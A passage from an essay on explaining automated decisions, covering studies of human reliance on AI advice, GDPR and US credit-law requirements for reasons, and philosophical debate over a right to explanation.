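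Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, recalls that automated calculations replaced many British school students' exams in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The calculations factored in each school's expected performance, so students from weaker schools received lower grades. An excellent student at such a school could have lost marks because of what the authorities expected of her school. Telling her that most grades were accurate would have been a poor answer, even if true, and she could object to how she was graded only once she knew how the calculation worked.

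Krishnan's statistics would help with the kidney queue. If the hospital compared enough patients with similar medical needs, it would probably notice that people from Tom's district were waiting longer, and it could then correct the system for future patients. But it would still have to rerun Tom's case without the deduction to find out whether he had lost his place because of it.

### Accurate advice and poor decisions

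Buijsman replies to the reliabilists that even if only outcomes matter, the system's accuracy is not the same as the accuracy of the final decision. In high-stakes work, a person usually makes that decision after seeing the system's output.

Buijsman cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They gave an answer, saw the output of a system that was right 86% of the time, and could then change their answer. He reports that people without the system were right 55.5% of the time and people with it 53.9%. When participants disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

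Too much trust can also do harm. Buijsman reports a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate. They spent less time on the task and clicked less often, apparently because they had stopped checking.

These results show that a good system can fail to improve decisions, but not that explanations would fix this. Buijsman admits that most experiments with explanations have found little or no benefit. Participants in these experiments typically saw which inputs had mattered most, or what change would have altered the output. He replies that they were also no better at predicting the system, so the "explanations" had not really explained it. That may be right, but it also lets him discount evidence against his thesis. A few studies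 support him better. In these, researchers designed explanations to make the output easier to check, and people relied less on wrong answers and performed better overall. But a sound argument might help people check an answer even if the system never used that argument, so these studies may be better evidence for justifications than for faithful explanations.

His second argument concerns mistakes that people discover later. Someone who disputes the data behind a decision needs only to see the data, but someone who accepts the data and disputes the reasoning has to know what the reasoning was. Engineers face a similar problem when they try to prevent a mistake from recurring. Tesla's driving software once took the full moon for an orange traffic light, and it is easy to guess that the moon's shape and colour were responsible, but subtler mistakes are harder to diagnose from the outputs alone.

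Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results, nobody can object to its outcomes. He proposes giving such systems, rather than banning them, work that leaves a person able to explain the final decision without mentioning them. One system he describes suggests which tests to run on a patient who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results, which she understands. In a breast cancer screening trial, one radiologist and one AI system examined the images independently, and a woman went for further tests if either flagged something.

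His third case is a health insurer. A system scores each claim, and the company pays automatically if the score is high enough. An employee examines all the other claims without any advice from the system. Anyone whose claim is rejected can therefore get the reasons from the person who rejected it.

This is the most practical proposal in the debate, but an improper factor can still affect the earlier stage, when the system chooses which cases people examine. Suppose the insurer receives 100 claims from a city and 100 from the countryside, all equally doubtful. The system pays 60 of the city claims automatically but only 20 of the country ones. Employees examine the remaining 40 city claims and 80 country claims and reject half of each group for good reasons, which makes 20 rejections in the city and 40 in the countryside. Every rejected claimant receives a true and complete account of the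 employee's decision, but cannot learn from it that country people were twice as likely to be rejected because the system sent more of their claims for examination. The sepsis system has a similar weakness, since a doctor explaining a decision will not mention a test that nobody suggested.

### What the law requires

The leading European case began with a phone contract for €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused it to a customer, known as CK, because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. Insufficient creditworthiness is a legitimate reason to refuse a contract, so CK already had a reason that would have justified the decision if true. But she had no way to find out how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its finding.

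The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's highest court explained what this means in February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her only the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

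In the small loan model with three weights, an applicant with an income, a past default and no steady job scores 3 and needs 4. Sending her the inequality would probably not satisfy the Court. The bank could instead tell her that it counts income, past defaults and steady work, that income counts most but is not enough by itself, and that either a clean record or a steady job would have got her the loan.

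The Court therefore requires a faithful explanation. A full trace of a neural network would be no use to a customer, but MYCIN's printed rules might have worked quite well. A reason someone thought of afterwards would not be enough, however good, because the company never applied it. The same seems true of a formula that LIME fits to the model after the decision.

The explanation need not show that the company's principles are good. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that where the GDPR permits a fully automated decision with serious effects, the person can also ask for human intervention, give her own view and contest the result. Somebody has to justify the principles once she challenges them.

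The United States has no general right of this kind, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons. These reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored", a requirement quoted in a circular from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance agency. The agency had also interpreted the law to mean that a lender could not use its model's complexity as an excuse for failing to explain a refusal. It withdrew its circulars on this point in May 2025, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes clear that the duty in the statute remained.

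This rule requires less than a trace, because the lender has to state only its principal reasons, not the steps from them to the refusal. It also rules out the appeal court's approach. If a lender refused someone for a short employment history, then found a better reason in her debts and put only that in the letter, the justification would be sound but the lender would have broken the rule.

An accurate list of factors can still hide discrimination. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. Suppose that in some town most applicants with a short rental history are Black. A denial letter that gives "short rental history" as the reason would be true, but a Black applicant could not tell from it that the factor was standing in for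 her race.

Outcome statistics could reveal this, as Krishnan would expect, but they now carry less legal weight in American lending. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* describes an April 2026 rule that removes the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a practice that looked neutral could count as discrimination because of its unequal effects. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenges the rule in court.

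From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose that they use AI, show customers all the data used to deny them a loan or an account, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). These duties would have been enough for Alex, whose debt the bank's language model had recorded wrongly. They cover the premises of a decision, much as MYCIN's "You said so" did. A customer harmed by a faulty rule would have to rely on the law's separate requirement that companies explain consequential decisions.

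### Is there a right to an explanation?

These laws might still be a mistake, but the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends such a right in *The Right to Explanation*. In Buijsman's summary, she argues that people need explanations to speak up for themselves, both to plan how to get what they want from a system of rules and to hold someone to account when it treats them unfairly. CK needed an explanation for both purposes.

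Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. They consider several forms the right might take, including a right to an explanation of one official decision and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They also see no good grounds for demanding more justification of automated decisions than of comparable policies based on social or natural science. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

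Their point about better means is strong when the worry is a pattern. Comparing thousands of a lender's decisions is usually a more efficient way to find out whether it discriminates than explaining them one at a time. The claim about rarity is less secure. Tom's case is one of the exceptions, and the hospital would have recorded it as an ordinary decision with a good reason. If nobody can explain a system's decisions, it is hard to know how many such cases there are. A right can also be worth having even if few people need it, as the right to appeal would be if appeal courts upheld nearly every verdict.

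The burden of explaining matters too, because a right imposes a duty on somebody. Cordasco and colleagues (2026) argue that some decisions require people to discover the right criteria as they go, and that requiring a full explanation would make those decisions worse. Herbert might reject a promising but unusual applicant because his reasons for preferring her were hard to state. They conclude that the interest in speaking up for oneself can't support a general right, although legality, fairness and trust sometimes require a full explanation. Babic and colleagues suggest a graduated scheme for justifications, which would also suit explanations. Nobody would have to defend each trade by an automated trading program. Patients waiting for scarce organs would have a strong claim to reasons, and for many decisions in between, people would receive reasons if they applied for them.

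Another objection is that a machine's reasons don't do what reasons do in law. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four purposes of giving reasons: to improve the decision, to let people challenge it, to respect the human beings on both sides, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. An official who knows she must give reasons thinks more slowly and prefers a decision she can defend. A model is under no such pressure, so its explanations serve the first three purposes poorly. They serve the fourth very well, and Wasserman Rozen and colleagues worry that a fluent explanation can lead people to accept a decision they ought to challenge.

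The same objection applies to justifications that people write for a model's decisions. If the hospital's staff only write letters after the system has ranked the patients, the letters don't improve the ranking. Requiring reasons can improve it if the staff must write them before the ranking takes effect and may change the ranking when they can't find good reasons. They would then have caught the queue in which every white patient came first. The requirement would not have helped Tom against Carl, because the staff would quickly have found a good reason for the ranking.

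Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warned of a "transparency fallacy", the illusion that giving people information also gives them a remedy. Individuals seldom have the time or knowledge to use the information, so Edwards and Veale wanted more attention paid to other measures, such as impact assessments and agencies that act on users' behalf. Tom will never see Dana's letter, but an inspector with access to both letters could notice that the hospital's reasons changed from one month to the next, and could have the system rank the same patients again with different addresses.
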